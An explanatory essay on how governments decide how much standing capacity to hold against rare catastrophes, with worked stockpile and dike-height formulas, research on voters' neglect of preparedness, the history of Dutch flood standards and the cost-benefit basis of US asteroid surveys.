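# How governments decide how much standing capacity to hold against rare catastrophes

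## What standing capacity is and how its size can be worked out

Standing capacity is the stocks, equipment, sites, staff and monitoring that a government keeps ready for an emergency. Governments hold it against floods, pandemics, oil embargoes, asteroid impacts and attacks on the capital. The newest example is the specialists Britain and the United States have employed since 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Governments pay for standing capacity every year, but most of the benefit comes only if disaster strikes, which may take decades or never happen. They have to choose a number of doses, barrels or metres of dike, and trial and error is little help because rare disasters allow too few trials.

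Surge capacity is the extra output or staff that a government can add once an emergency has begun. It can replace some standing capacity. If factories can meet the whole demand for masks within a month of an outbreak, the stockpile needs to hold about a month's worth. But a vaccine plant can triple its output in an emergency only if it is still operating, and somebody has to pay to keep it open until then. Some of what planners count as surge capacity is therefore really standing capacity.

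### The forms it takes

Stored goods are the simplest form of standing capacity. Their holding cost, meaning the yearly cost of keeping capacity ready, includes rent, guards, stock checks and above all replacement, because most goods expire. When nobody can know the right product in advance, as with a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, a government may instead pay a manufacturer to keep a production line ready. The country then gets the product sooner, but has none in stock on the first day.

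Monitoring, such as a telescope survey or a laboratory network for detecting new influenza strains, continuously produces information, but the information is useful only if somebody can act on it. Trained staff are even harder to treat as a stock, because people resign and their skills fade without practice. But they can do useful work between emergencies, unlike a crate of respirators. Fixed defences such as dikes and bunkers require most of their spending at the start, last for generations and are very hard to resize.

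The way planners work out how much capacity to hold depends on whether a small amount of it is useful. A tenth of a medicine stockpile can treat roughly a tenth of the patients, so planners can consider it one unit at a time. But an incomplete ring of dikes protects nobody, and a laboratory with one virologist may be unable to run even one test safely. Capacity of this kind has a minimum useful size, so it makes sense to compare whole designs.

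### Four ways to settle the number

A sizing rule is a government's method for deciding how much capacity to hold. Of the four common rules, economists prefer cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the money value of the harm it should prevent. Planners add capacity as long as the next increment prevents harm worth more than the increment costs. The Dutch dike formula is the classic example. The method needs a probability, an estimate of damage and a money value for lives, and people can dispute all three.

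Many governments plan for a scenario instead of estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Officials choose one bad case, often a "reasonable worst case" (severe but plausible), and buy enough to meet it. This is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but choosing the scenario still involves a judgement about likelihood, such as when officials plan for an epidemic that infects half the population rather than a quarter or three quarters. The method also sets no limit on spending if meeting the scenario turns out to be ruinously expensive.

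Legislators sometimes write a target into law instead, such as a share of dangerous asteroids to find or a number of days of oil imports to hold. A legal target can outlast the government that set it, and auditors can measure progress against it, but it can also become outdated. Setting a target also does not fund it. An authorisation only permits spending, and the legislature must still vote the money through an appropriation.

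Under the remaining rule, officials take last year's budget, adjust it a little and buy as much capacity as it allows. Few people would defend this method, but it probably sets the size of more programmes than the other rules do. In practice governments combine the rules. Planners use a scenario or a calculation to derive a requirement, the quantity they say the country needs, and the budget then determines how much of it the government buys.

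### A formula for a stock

Suppose a government is deciding how many units of some medical item to hold. Keeping one more unit for a year costs about the same whether it is the first or the hundred-millionth. The benefit is another matter. The first unit will find a patient in almost any crisis, the hundred-millionth only in the very worst. So the expected benefit of one more unit falls as the stock grows, and the place to stop is where it has fallen to the holding cost:

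holding cost of one more unit = yearly chance of a crisis × chance that the crisis needs that unit × value of the unit in use

In symbols:

h = p × P(D > Q) × v

Here h is the holding cost per unit per year, p the yearly chance of a crisis, D the demand in a crisis, Q the size of the stock and v the value of a unit in use. P(D > Q) is the chance that demand in a crisis exceeds the stock. This is a relative of what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Dividing both sides by p × v gives the form that planners can use:

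P(D > Q) = h / (p × v)

In an invented example, an item costs $0.75 and lasts five years, so replacing it costs $0.15 a year. Storage and staff add $0.05, which brings the annual holding cost (h) to $0.20. If the chance of a crisis (p) is 2% a year and the value of a unit in use (v) is $50, then p × v is $1 and h / (p × v) is 0.2. Demand should therefore exceed the stock in 20% of crises, and the stock should cover demand in the other 80%. A planner who raised coverage to 99% would be paying $0.20 a year for each of the final units, for an expected return of $0.01.

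The formula also shows how a government can gain without learning more about the threat. If the same item lasted ten years, replacement would cost $0.075 a year, the holding cost would fall to $0.125, and the best coverage would rise to nearly 88%. Surge capacity lowers v. If the government could reliably buy the item for $10 during the crisis, a stored unit would save it only $10, the ratio would become 1, and the government would have no reason to hold more than the amount that every crisis needs.

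The least reliable number is usually p, the chance of a crisis. If the true chance is 0.4% or 10% instead of 2%, how much the best stock changes depends on how demand varies between crises. The table shows two possibilities, both with average demand of 50 million units. In one, every level from zero to 100 million is equally likely. In the other, demand follows an exponential distribution, so most crises are modest and a few are enormous.

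| Yearly chance of a crisis | Share of crises to cover | Best stock, demand evenly spread | Best stock, demand with a long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 80% | 80 million | 80 million |
| 10% | 96% | 96 million | 161 million |

A fivefold error in estimating the chance of a rare event is quite ordinary, and it can decide whether the right choice is a full warehouse or an empty one. Overestimating the chance also has a different cost from underestimating it. With long-tailed demand, a country that holds 80 million units loses about $8 million a year on average if the true chance is 0.4%, and forgoes about $24 million a year if it is 10%.

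A planner who can't choose between the three probabilities should use their average, because expected benefit is proportional to p. If the three are equally credible, the average is about 4.1% and the stock should cover about 90% of crises. This is noticeably more than the middle estimate implies, because the high estimate has the most influence on the average. Uncertainty about how often crises come is therefore a reason to hold more, at least when the estimates differ by multiples, as they do here.

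### Pricing later years and lives

The formula compares one year's cost with the same year's risk. A government pays for a dike now, but the protection lasts a century. To compare the two, economists discount future benefits, counting them for less than present ones because money can earn a return in the meantime. At a rate of 4% a year, $1 of benefit in 30 years counts for about $0.31 today. The choice of rate greatly affects the value of anything long-lived. A barrier that prevents $1 million of expected damage every year forever is worth $25 million at 4% and $50 million at 2%.

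The value of a unit in use often depends on the lives it saves, and the standard tool for valuing these is the value of a statistical life. This is a price for small changes in risk, not the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. At that price, an item that lowers its user's chance of death by one in 200,000 is worth $50. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a rough rule of about a hundred times yearly consumption per person, and warns that estimates vary widely even for ordinary risks.

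### When the catastrophe is very large

Weitzman's main subject in that paper is a more serious problem, which he calls the dismal theorem. It begins from the kind of averaging that raised the best stock above. Analysts have to infer the spread of possible outcomes for an unprecedented disaster from a limited record. Once they allow for their uncertainty about that spread, extreme outcomes become more likely than any single best estimate would suggest. A bell curve turns into a curve with a "fat tail", in which probability falls slowly as disasters get larger.

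The argument also relies on the standard assumption that a lost dollar hurts more the poorer people are. As the scale of the disaster grows, its probability shrinks only as a power of the scale, while the harm from losing one more dollar grows exponentially. Because the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected value of having slightly more to consume in the future becomes infinite, and comparing costs with benefits no longer gives an answer.

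An infinity is easy to remove, and Weitzman does so himself by assuming a minimum level of consumption, a kind of death for civilisation. The result then depends on where this minimum is set. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, valuing civilisation per head at 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at 1% of today's living standard, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at 0.1%. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between those figures.

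Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs stronger conditions than it seems to, because fat tails alone aren't enough. In his simplified version, either the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and the pain of loss must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He finds this last condition unrealistic because real societies don't behave as it implies. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society with such preferences would pay it however small the chance of impact, even at odds with a million zeros.

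Nordhaus also looked for the fat tail in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to examine falls in output per head over ten-year periods. Large falls were common, and 11% of the observations belonged to periods with a fall of at least 15%. But deeper falls became rare too quickly for the theorem to apply, unless risk aversion was higher than economists normally observe. This half of his reply is less convincing than the other. Six decades of national wars and slumps are a poor sample of global catastrophes, since such a catastrophe might have prevented anyone from compiling the data.

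Nordhaus's more useful contribution is a practical test, which he explains with earthquakes. Planners might begin by ignoring any earthquake with less than a 1% chance a year, and find that buildings should stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance levels off, the rare events don't matter much or matter only up to a point, and cost-benefit analysis works. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the calculation has no stable answer. Nordhaus adds that the test should apply to the decision, not the size of the disaster. For example, if no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they have no bearing on how much to spend.

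Weitzman accepts that the problem raised by his dismal theorem disappears when total damage is limited. The damage from a flood in one province or a shortage of one drug is limited, so the theorem is no objection to the stock formula in most of its uses. It is harder to dismiss for a large asteroid, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, raise a different difficulty, which doesn't depend on fat tails. Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and at that date. Under their assumptions, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of the two, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend both projects.

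But people would give up at most 60% to prevent both catastrophes, not 80%, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes the second more painful. After paying for one project, they would give up at most 33% of what remains to prevent the other catastrophe, but the second project still costs 35%. Preventing exactly one is therefore best, though preventing both is better than preventing neither.

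Preventing threats in order of severity can lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck construct an example with three catastrophes. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but the best policy overall is to prevent only the other two. They also apply their method to seven real threats, using rough guesses for likelihood and cost. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) reports that society should avert five, though averting any of the seven would be worthwhile if considered alone. The two it should not avert include the most damaging, a climate catastrophe that permanently removes 20% of output.

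Martin and Pindyck's result shouldn't much worry someone who is sizing a stockpile. They say the usual rule holds for projects that are small relative to the economy, such as a dam against local flooding, provided there aren't too many of them. A programme that costs a few hundred million dollars a year doesn't reduce a rich country's wealth enough to change its other choices. The result matters for policies that would take a percent or more of national income. Smaller programmes compete politically for a fixed budget.

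### Why the money is hard to sustain

Even when the calculations clearly favour more capacity, a legislature has to keep funding it through years without a catastrophe. The best-known evidence on whether voters reward this comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The study combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the 3,141 US counties, excluding Alaska from the voting analysis. Healy and Malhotra separated relief spending, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more of either kind in the three years before the vote, allowing for the county's usual leanings and the national mood.

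Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Federal spending fits those incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

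Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of the neglected spending. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next. Because damage was about 70 times larger than the spending, this works out to $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar within a single cycle. Their estimate rises to about $15 when they include later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation.

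People quote the $15 far more often than its uncertainty. Given the standard error on the underlying estimate, the single-cycle return could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project in the queue would probably return less. The case for spending more than $195 million still holds, but multiplying a new stockpile's budget by 15 would not give a reliable estimate of its benefit.

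A result from Healy and Malhotra may explain why voters ignore preparedness despite its value. When they separated relief payments to individuals from collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. Collective relief did no better than preparedness. This suggests that standing capacity may be unpopular mainly because it is a shared good that pays individuals nothing directly, and that its timing matters less.

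Later studies of real elections mostly agree that voters don't reward prevention. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A disaster hurt their chances, and having a prevention plan didn't help them, even though such plans reduced the harm to local budgets. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reports instead that disasters helped sitting mayors, but only when they struck close to the vote. A disaster six or nine months earlier brought no advantage. If voters forget a disaster that quickly, they are unlikely to reward preparations for one that never came.

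One exception fits the point about private benefits. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages. Neighbourhoods that received it supported the governing party more than similar neighbourhoods that didn't. The programme prepared people for future shortages, but it went to particular homes and was visible.

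Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. To check real behaviour, they found 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them this way.

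Eleven referendums is a small sample, and people can be more willing to support a hypothetical tax than a real one. Still, the survey and the election studies are compatible, because people had different amounts of information in each. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, and referendum voters see the measure on the ballot paper. In an ordinary election, hardly anyone knows whether the incumbent has kept the emergency stores full, so Healy and Malhotra were probably measuring how people vote with very little information.

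Politicians face a further risk if voters do notice their precautions. In the formal model in *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), an incumbent loses office if a disaster strikes, but voters may also punish her for precautions they later judge wasteful. Successful preparation can look much like unnecessary spending, since nothing terrible happens in either case.

Legislators may also be misreading the public. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation. Gilens and colleagues suspect that officials who believe this don't publicise the preparedness they do fund. Voters then don't hear about it and don't give credit for it at the next election, which seems to confirm the officials'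 belief.

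## Dutch flood defences: a size worked out by formula

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. It killed more than 1,800 people, flooded over 150,000 hectares and caused losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent a repeat. The commission advised closing four of the delta's six sea arms. The other two led to the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp and had to stay open, so the dikes along them had to be higher.

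It was hard to say how much higher the dikes should be. Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built to the highest flood on record, and the 1953 flood had far exceeded that level. In October 1953 the head of the hydraulic laboratory at Delft asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, which had a provisional answer by December. Van Dantzig (1956) published the method, which means choosing the dike height with the lowest total cost, in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

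### Van Dantzig's calculation

The first ingredient is the chance of a flood. In 1939 an engineer named Wemelsfelder had plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland exceeded each level, and on logarithmic paper the points lay close to a straight line. This means that every extra bit of height divides the yearly chance of a flood by the same factor. After the disaster, statisticians at the Mathematical Centre looked separately at one group of storms and found that 25 centimetres of extra height halved the chance. No height brings it to zero. In symbols, if p₀ is the yearly chance of a flood at the present height and X is the number of metres added:

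p = p₀ × e^(−αX)

Here α measures how quickly the chance falls with height. Van Dantzig assumed that if the water rises above the level at which the dike may break, everything behind it, worth V in total, is lost. The expected loss is then p × V a year. Discounted at a yearly rate r, a loss of that size every year for ever has a present value of p × V / r.

Building costs are simpler. Starting work costs a fixed sum, I₀, and each added metre costs k. The total to minimise is therefore:

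total cost = I₀ + kX + p₀ × V × e^(−αX) / r

Raising the dike by a little more adds k per metre to the building cost and removes α × p × V / r per metre from the expected losses. The saving shrinks as the dike rises, and the best height is where it has fallen to k:

X = (1/α) × ln(α × p₀ × V / (r × k))

The same condition gives the best flood probability directly, as p = r × k / (α × V). This formula closely resembles the one for a stock, with the yearly interest on a metre of dike as the holding cost.

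In the example from Van Dantzig's paper, the dike is 4.25 metres high and the yearly chance of a flood is 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. The land behind it is worth 10 billion guilders, raising the dike costs 42 million guilders per metre, α is 2.6, and the discount rate is 2% after subtracting the growth of wealth. The best increase is then 1.83 metres, which brings the dike to about 6.08 metres and the yearly chance of a flood to roughly 1 in 31,000. The table leaves out the fixed cost, which affects whether to raise the dike but not by how much.

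| Metres added | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost (million guilders) | Expected losses (million guilders) | Total (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 260 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 3,500 | 42 | 141 | 183 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 13,000 | 63 | 38 | 101 |
| 1.83 | 1 in 31,000 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 2 | 1 in 48,000 | 84 | 10 | 94 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 175,000 | 105 | 3 | 108 |

The first metre of added height saves about forty times what it costs. Near the best height, the total cost hardly changes, even though the chance of a flood falls more than tenfold between 1.5 and 2.5 metres.

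Errors in the inputs also have little effect on the best height, because the formula takes their logarithm. A fivefold error in p₀, large enough to decide whether the medical warehouse is full or empty, changes the best height by only 62 centimetres, a difference that costs 26 million guilders.

In his fuller version, Van Dantzig assumed that the dikes would sink relative to the sea by perhaps 0.7 metres a century and that engineers would periodically restore the lost height. Because he still didn't trust the constants, he gave each one its most unfavourable realistic value. He also doubled the value of the land to cover lives and other intangible losses, and got 6.73 metres. He considered that combination rather pessimistic and settled on roughly 6.00 metres as reasonable.

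He used the doubling because he had no good way to account for deaths. Applied to the 1953 flood, it would have priced each life at about a million guilders, which he thought far too high for a general norm. But any price he found acceptable would have added almost nothing to the height of the dikes. He concluded that the responsible authorities had to choose the multiplier, because mathematics and economics couldn't determine it.

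### From 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 10,000

For central Holland, the low-lying area that includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, the calculation done for the Delta Commission gave a best flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year. The government adopted a standard of 1 in 10,000, but this was the yearly chance of the water exceeding a level that the dike had to withstand safely, rather than the chance of a flood. Engineers also added a margin for waves and other uncertainties, so a dike built to the standard shouldn't break as soon as the water passes that level.

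If 25 centimetres halves the chance of flooding, a margin of about 90 centimetres would close the whole gap. Without that margin, the true flood chance would be 1 in 10,000 and the total cost, on the inputs in the table, would be about 109 million guilders, modestly above the minimum of 93 million. People living behind the dike might be more concerned about the extra risk than this difference in cost suggests.

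The standard concerned only the height of the water. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* notes that van Dantzig's approach considers only water coming over the top. Dikes also fail when water seeps underneath and carries away sand, or when a soaked slope slides. A dike could therefore meet the height requirement and still have a much higher chance of failing than 1 in 125,000.

### Correcting for growth

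The formula had an error that took half a century to correct. Van Dantzig allowed for the growth of wealth when he added up future losses, but he assumed that later work on the dikes would only restore the height lost to sinking. Each round of work therefore returned the chance of a flood to the same value, while the property at risk kept growing.

Eijgenraam revised the method at the CPB, the Dutch government's economic analysis bureau, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006). The paper's press release called the method behind the legal standards incomplete and incorrect. A later paper by Eijgenraam, *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, explained that the key quantity in a growing economy is the expected yearly loss. Under some conditions, the best policy keeps this loss within a fixed band. When economic growth and subsidence push it to the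 top of the band, engineers raise the dike enough to bring it back to the bottom, and then wait.

It makes sense to raise dikes in large steps, with long waits between them, because moving the machinery in and buying out the neighbours costs much the same for 10 centimetres as for 60. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* later gave a simple explicit solution with this repeating pattern. With van Dantzig's α of 2.6 and growth of 2% a year, the value behind a dike doubles in 35 years, and the dike needs 27 centimetres of extra height to hold the expected loss steady. Sinking at 0.7 metres a century adds another 25 centimetres over the same period, so a dike that was the right height in 1960 would have been about half a metre too low by 1995.

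In 2008 a second Delta Committee proposed raising the legal standards at least tenfold to account for growth in population and wealth since 1953, at a cost of about €11.5 billion. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* tested the proposal with the revised method and found that higher standards were efficient in only three critical regions. An earlier application to the Rhine and Meuse had also found the existing standards efficient on average, according to Kind (2014), whose cost-benefit study was part of the groundwork for the new standards. Correcting the mathematics saved money by showing where a general increase would have been wasted.

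### The standards since 2017

The standards that took effect in 2017 replaced the water level with the probability of a flood from any cause. They also capped each person's risk of death, which van Dantzig had not tried. Nobody behind a primary dike (one that holds back the sea, the large lakes or the main rivers) may face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

To turn the cap into a requirement for a dike, planners need to know how deadly a flood would be and how many people could leave in time. Suppose a flood would kill 1% of those still in the area, and half the population could get out. A resident's chance of dying in a flood is then 0.5%, and the cap allows the dike to fail once in 500 years. If nine in ten could get out, the cap would allow a failure once in 100 years.

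The cap sets a minimum level of protection. The standard is stricter where a flood could do great economic damage, kill a large group of people or knock out infrastructure of national importance. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore raise protection above the minimum but not lower it, so a thinly populated polder gets a dike that meets the cap even if the value of its farms doesn't justify the expense. For nearly all stretches, the alert levels set in 2017 ran from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Managers should start planning work when a stretch reaches its alert level. The legal limit usually allows a probability about three times higher.

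The government reviews the standards every twelve years, and the first review has mostly led to proposals to loosen them. In a letter to parliament, *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), the water minister reported that 36 of the 237 stretches were candidates for a change. Earlier planners had made cautious assumptions about evacuation, and newer simulations showed that floods in some places would be less deadly. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the minister intends to move the standard from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would remove most of a planned strengthening project. Two stretches on the river Waal would go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000. They have recently been strengthened or soon will be, so the benefit there is that the new dikes will last longer.

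### Where the money comes from

Dutch flood protection is partly shielded from voters' neglect of preparedness because it has its own institutions and funding. Regional water boards, some with medieval origins, manage most of the dikes. They have elected councils and levy their own taxes on residents and property owners, so spending on dikes doesn't have to compete with schools or hospitals for the same local budget.

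The national share comes from the Delta Fund, a separate part of the state budget for water works. Each September the government publishes a new Delta Programme, a plan prepared under a Delta Commissioner whose job is to look decades ahead. Since 2014 the state and the water boards have split the cost of the main dike-strengthening programme evenly. A board that strengthens a dike gets about 90% of the cost from the joint budget and pays the rest itself. This protects small boards from ruinous bills but gives them little reason to economise. The minister concedes in the letter that the programme's incentives for efficiency don't always work.

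A dedicated fund doesn't guarantee enough money either. Parliament still votes on the Delta Fund's budget every year. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts the budget for 2015 to 2050 at about €29 billion and the expected costs at about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion. These totals include freshwater supply and other measures as well as dikes. The gap is mainly because more dikes need work than planners had thought.

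Van den Dikkenberg (2026), in *Waterschappen willen miljarden investeren*, reports that the water boards must also rebuild 56 sewage treatment works over the next twelve years, partly to meet new European rules, at a cost of €22 billion. It is doubtful that they can spend the money on time, because nitrogen emissions are limited and there is a shortage of construction workers, who are also needed for dike projects.

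### Inspection and the backlog

Dike managers check every primary defence against its standard in national rounds. They finished the first round under the new standards in 2023, and the second runs until 2035. A stretch that fails goes into the strengthening programme, which must by law bring all such stretches up to standard by 1 January 2050.

In 2014 the government expected to strengthen about 1,500 kilometres of flood defences. By the end of the first round, the estimate had risen to about 2,000 kilometres. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reported a likely cost of €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion, against €12.6 billion set aside. Further analysis then reduced the estimated length to about 1,400 kilometres.

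In January 2026 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat reported that 230 of those 1,400 kilometres met the standard after ten years of work, an average of 23 kilometres a year. Finishing the other 1,170 by 2050 would take about 49 a year, about twice that pace. The ministry also said that costs were rising faster than inflation and that projects were missing milestones.

The pace should improve somewhat, since large projects take years before they count towards the total. The 2026 Delta Programme (Deltaprogramma) reported that more than 500 kilometres were in progress during 2024, with over 150 of them under construction. But it forecast that the share of people with the basic level of protection would rise only from 80% in 2020 to 83% in 2030, which leaves most of the remaining improvement for the last two decades. The previous programme's record isn't encouraging either. It began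 in 2007 and covers 362 kilometres, and the last of its 87 projects is due for completion in mid-2027, according to a 2025 report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The state and the water boards have now agreed on tighter central management, a different division of financial risk and extra money for 2030 to 2036. They will decide in 2030 whether they need still more to meet the deadline, according to the ministry's *Antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, its answers to questions about the fund's 2025 accounts. They will then have twenty years to act on that decision, and a project can easily take ten years.

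### Why a formula was usable

The Dutch had some unusual advantages that helped them take the calculation further than planners of other standing capacity usually do. Reliable records of water levels at Hook of Holland go back to 1888. Disastrous floods are rare, but they are extreme values of something that people measure all the time. High tides arrive twice a day, and each one adds a little information about the size of the next. Influenza pandemics and oil embargoes have no comparable record of smaller events.

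Even so, the planners extended Wemelsfelder's line, which was based on fifty years of tides, to events expected once in thousands of years. Van Dantzig tried two other statistical curves and found neither better, so he used the line. He noted, however, that the highest floods tended to lie above it, as if a different kind of storm had caused them.

The loss was also measurable, because a flood can destroy at most what lies behind the dike, and officials had reasonable estimates of what that was worth. Van Dantzig saw that this would no longer hold if a flood took so much land that the country lacked the resources to reclaim it. The loss would then jump, and at the extreme "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He could not put a probability or a cost on that case, so he left it out. The same kind of case troubled Weitzman half a century later.

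Finally, a single authority could act on the formula's result. The state sets a standard for every stretch by the same method and shares the cost with the boards that do the work. When administrators in the north asked for a separate approach for the Wadden islands, the minister refused, arguing that needlessly strict standards in one place would take money from urgent work elsewhere. Such a trade-off is possible only because the dikes in both places are in the same programme.

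The long water-level record is becoming a less reliable guide as the sea rises and river flows change. In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the cabinet that the climate was changing faster than planners had foreseen and that continuing on the present course was not an option. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) calls for preparing now to replace storm barriers including the Maeslantkering, the movable barrier that protects Rotterdam.

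## Asteroid surveys: a target in law without the money to meet it

The Dutch flood standards come with a fund and with water boards that have to meet them. The US Congress set an equally exact standard for finding asteroids but provided no money with it. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45%, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

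Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 48 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit. Nearly all are asteroids. Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out the points of light that have moved against the stars. The first observations give only a rough orbit, so other telescopes have to find the object again over the following days and weeks. The Minor Planet Center collects observations from around the world. A NASA centre in California then calculates precise orbits and looks for possible impacts over the next century.

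Early discovery matters because a small push has time to add up. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second moves it about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth, and orbits tend to magnify the shift. With one year's notice, the push would have to be ten times as strong. NASA showed in 2022 that it could push an asteroid, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. With only days or weeks of notice, governments could do little except evacuate people.

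An asteroid catalogue stays useful for longer than most standing capacity. Once astronomers have tracked an object well enough to rule out an impact, that finding usually holds for about a century. Each year's searching therefore adds to the protection already in place, whereas much of the yearly spending on a medical stockpile only replaces expired supplies.

### From 1 kilometre to 140 metres

In 1992 *The Spaceguard Survey*, a NASA workshop report, proposed an international network of search telescopes. The report focused on objects more than 1 kilometre across, because the impact of one could disrupt the climate and ruin harvests worldwide. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of these objects within ten years. Astronomers reached that goal in 2011, about three years late (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*,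 2017).

With that goal in sight, NASA asked a group of specialists in 2002 whether to look for smaller objects. In 2003 this group, the first Science Definition Team, recommended finding 90% of the "potentially hazardous" objects over 140 metres, meaning those whose orbits pass within 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's. Congress put the size and the percentage into the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, but applied them to all near-Earth objects.

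Only about a fifth of near-Earth objects are potentially hazardous, so the law covers about five times as many objects as the team had recommended. Many of the others can't threaten the Earth until their orbits have changed over thousands of years. The wider wording probably requires less than five times the work, since a telescope has to find an object before anyone can tell whether it is potentially hazardous. But it makes the official percentage a poor measure of how much danger remains.

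### How the teams valued a search

A second Science Definition Team, led by Stokes, repeated the first team's cost-benefit analysis in 2017 with better data. It began by estimating how many objects of each size exist and how often they hit the Earth. It put the number larger than 1 kilometre at 934, with an impact about every half a million years, and the number larger than 140 metres at about 25,000. It estimated that around half a million are larger than 50 metres and that one of these hits about every thousand years. Fifty metres is near the smallest size at which a stony asteroid does serious damage on the ground.

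To estimate the harm, the team simulated many asteroid impacts, varying the speed, density and location. It counted people as casualties if they were close enough for the blast to bring down houses or for the heat to cause third-degree burns. It also modelled tsunamis and, for the largest objects, disruption of the global climate. Most of the smaller simulated impacts harmed few people or nobody, because they happened over the sea, over empty land or high in the atmosphere, and a small number with very high casualties account for most of the average.

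| Diameter of asteroid | Average casualties per impact |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | 400 |
| 100 metres | 8,300 |
| 140 metres | 44,000 |
| 300 metres | 197,000 |
| 500 metres | 1.2 million |
| 1 kilometre | 111 million |
| 2 kilometres | 936 million |

Multiplying the harm from an impact by its frequency gives an expected loss per year. Objects between 126 and 159 metres, for example, account for about 2.1 expected casualties a year. The average 140-metre impact causes about 44,000 casualties, which implies one impact in that range about every 20,000 years. Objects of all sizes up to 10 kilometres account for about 2,500 expected casualties a year, 98% of them from impacts with global effects.

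That total would apply if astronomers had found no asteroids. An asteroid they have tracked and cleared no longer adds to the risk, and if they found one on a collision course, governments would have years to act. The team therefore removed the objects that existing telescopes were likely to find by the start of 2023, which left about 180 casualties a year.

The 2017 team then put a dollar value on the remaining risk. It took $10.4 million as the US value of a statistical life and used 20% of that, $2.08 million, as a world average. For property damage, it divided the recorded losses from nearly 5,000 natural disasters by the number of deaths, which gave $1.77 million per death. The 2003 team had assumed that each death came with the loss of 20 years of economic output per person, which is only about $210,000 in the 2017 team's figures. With injuries included, the remaining risk came to about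 $757 million a year.

The value of a new telescope is the part of that risk it removes:

yearly benefit = sum over all sizes of (extra share of objects found × expected impacts per year × cost of one impact)

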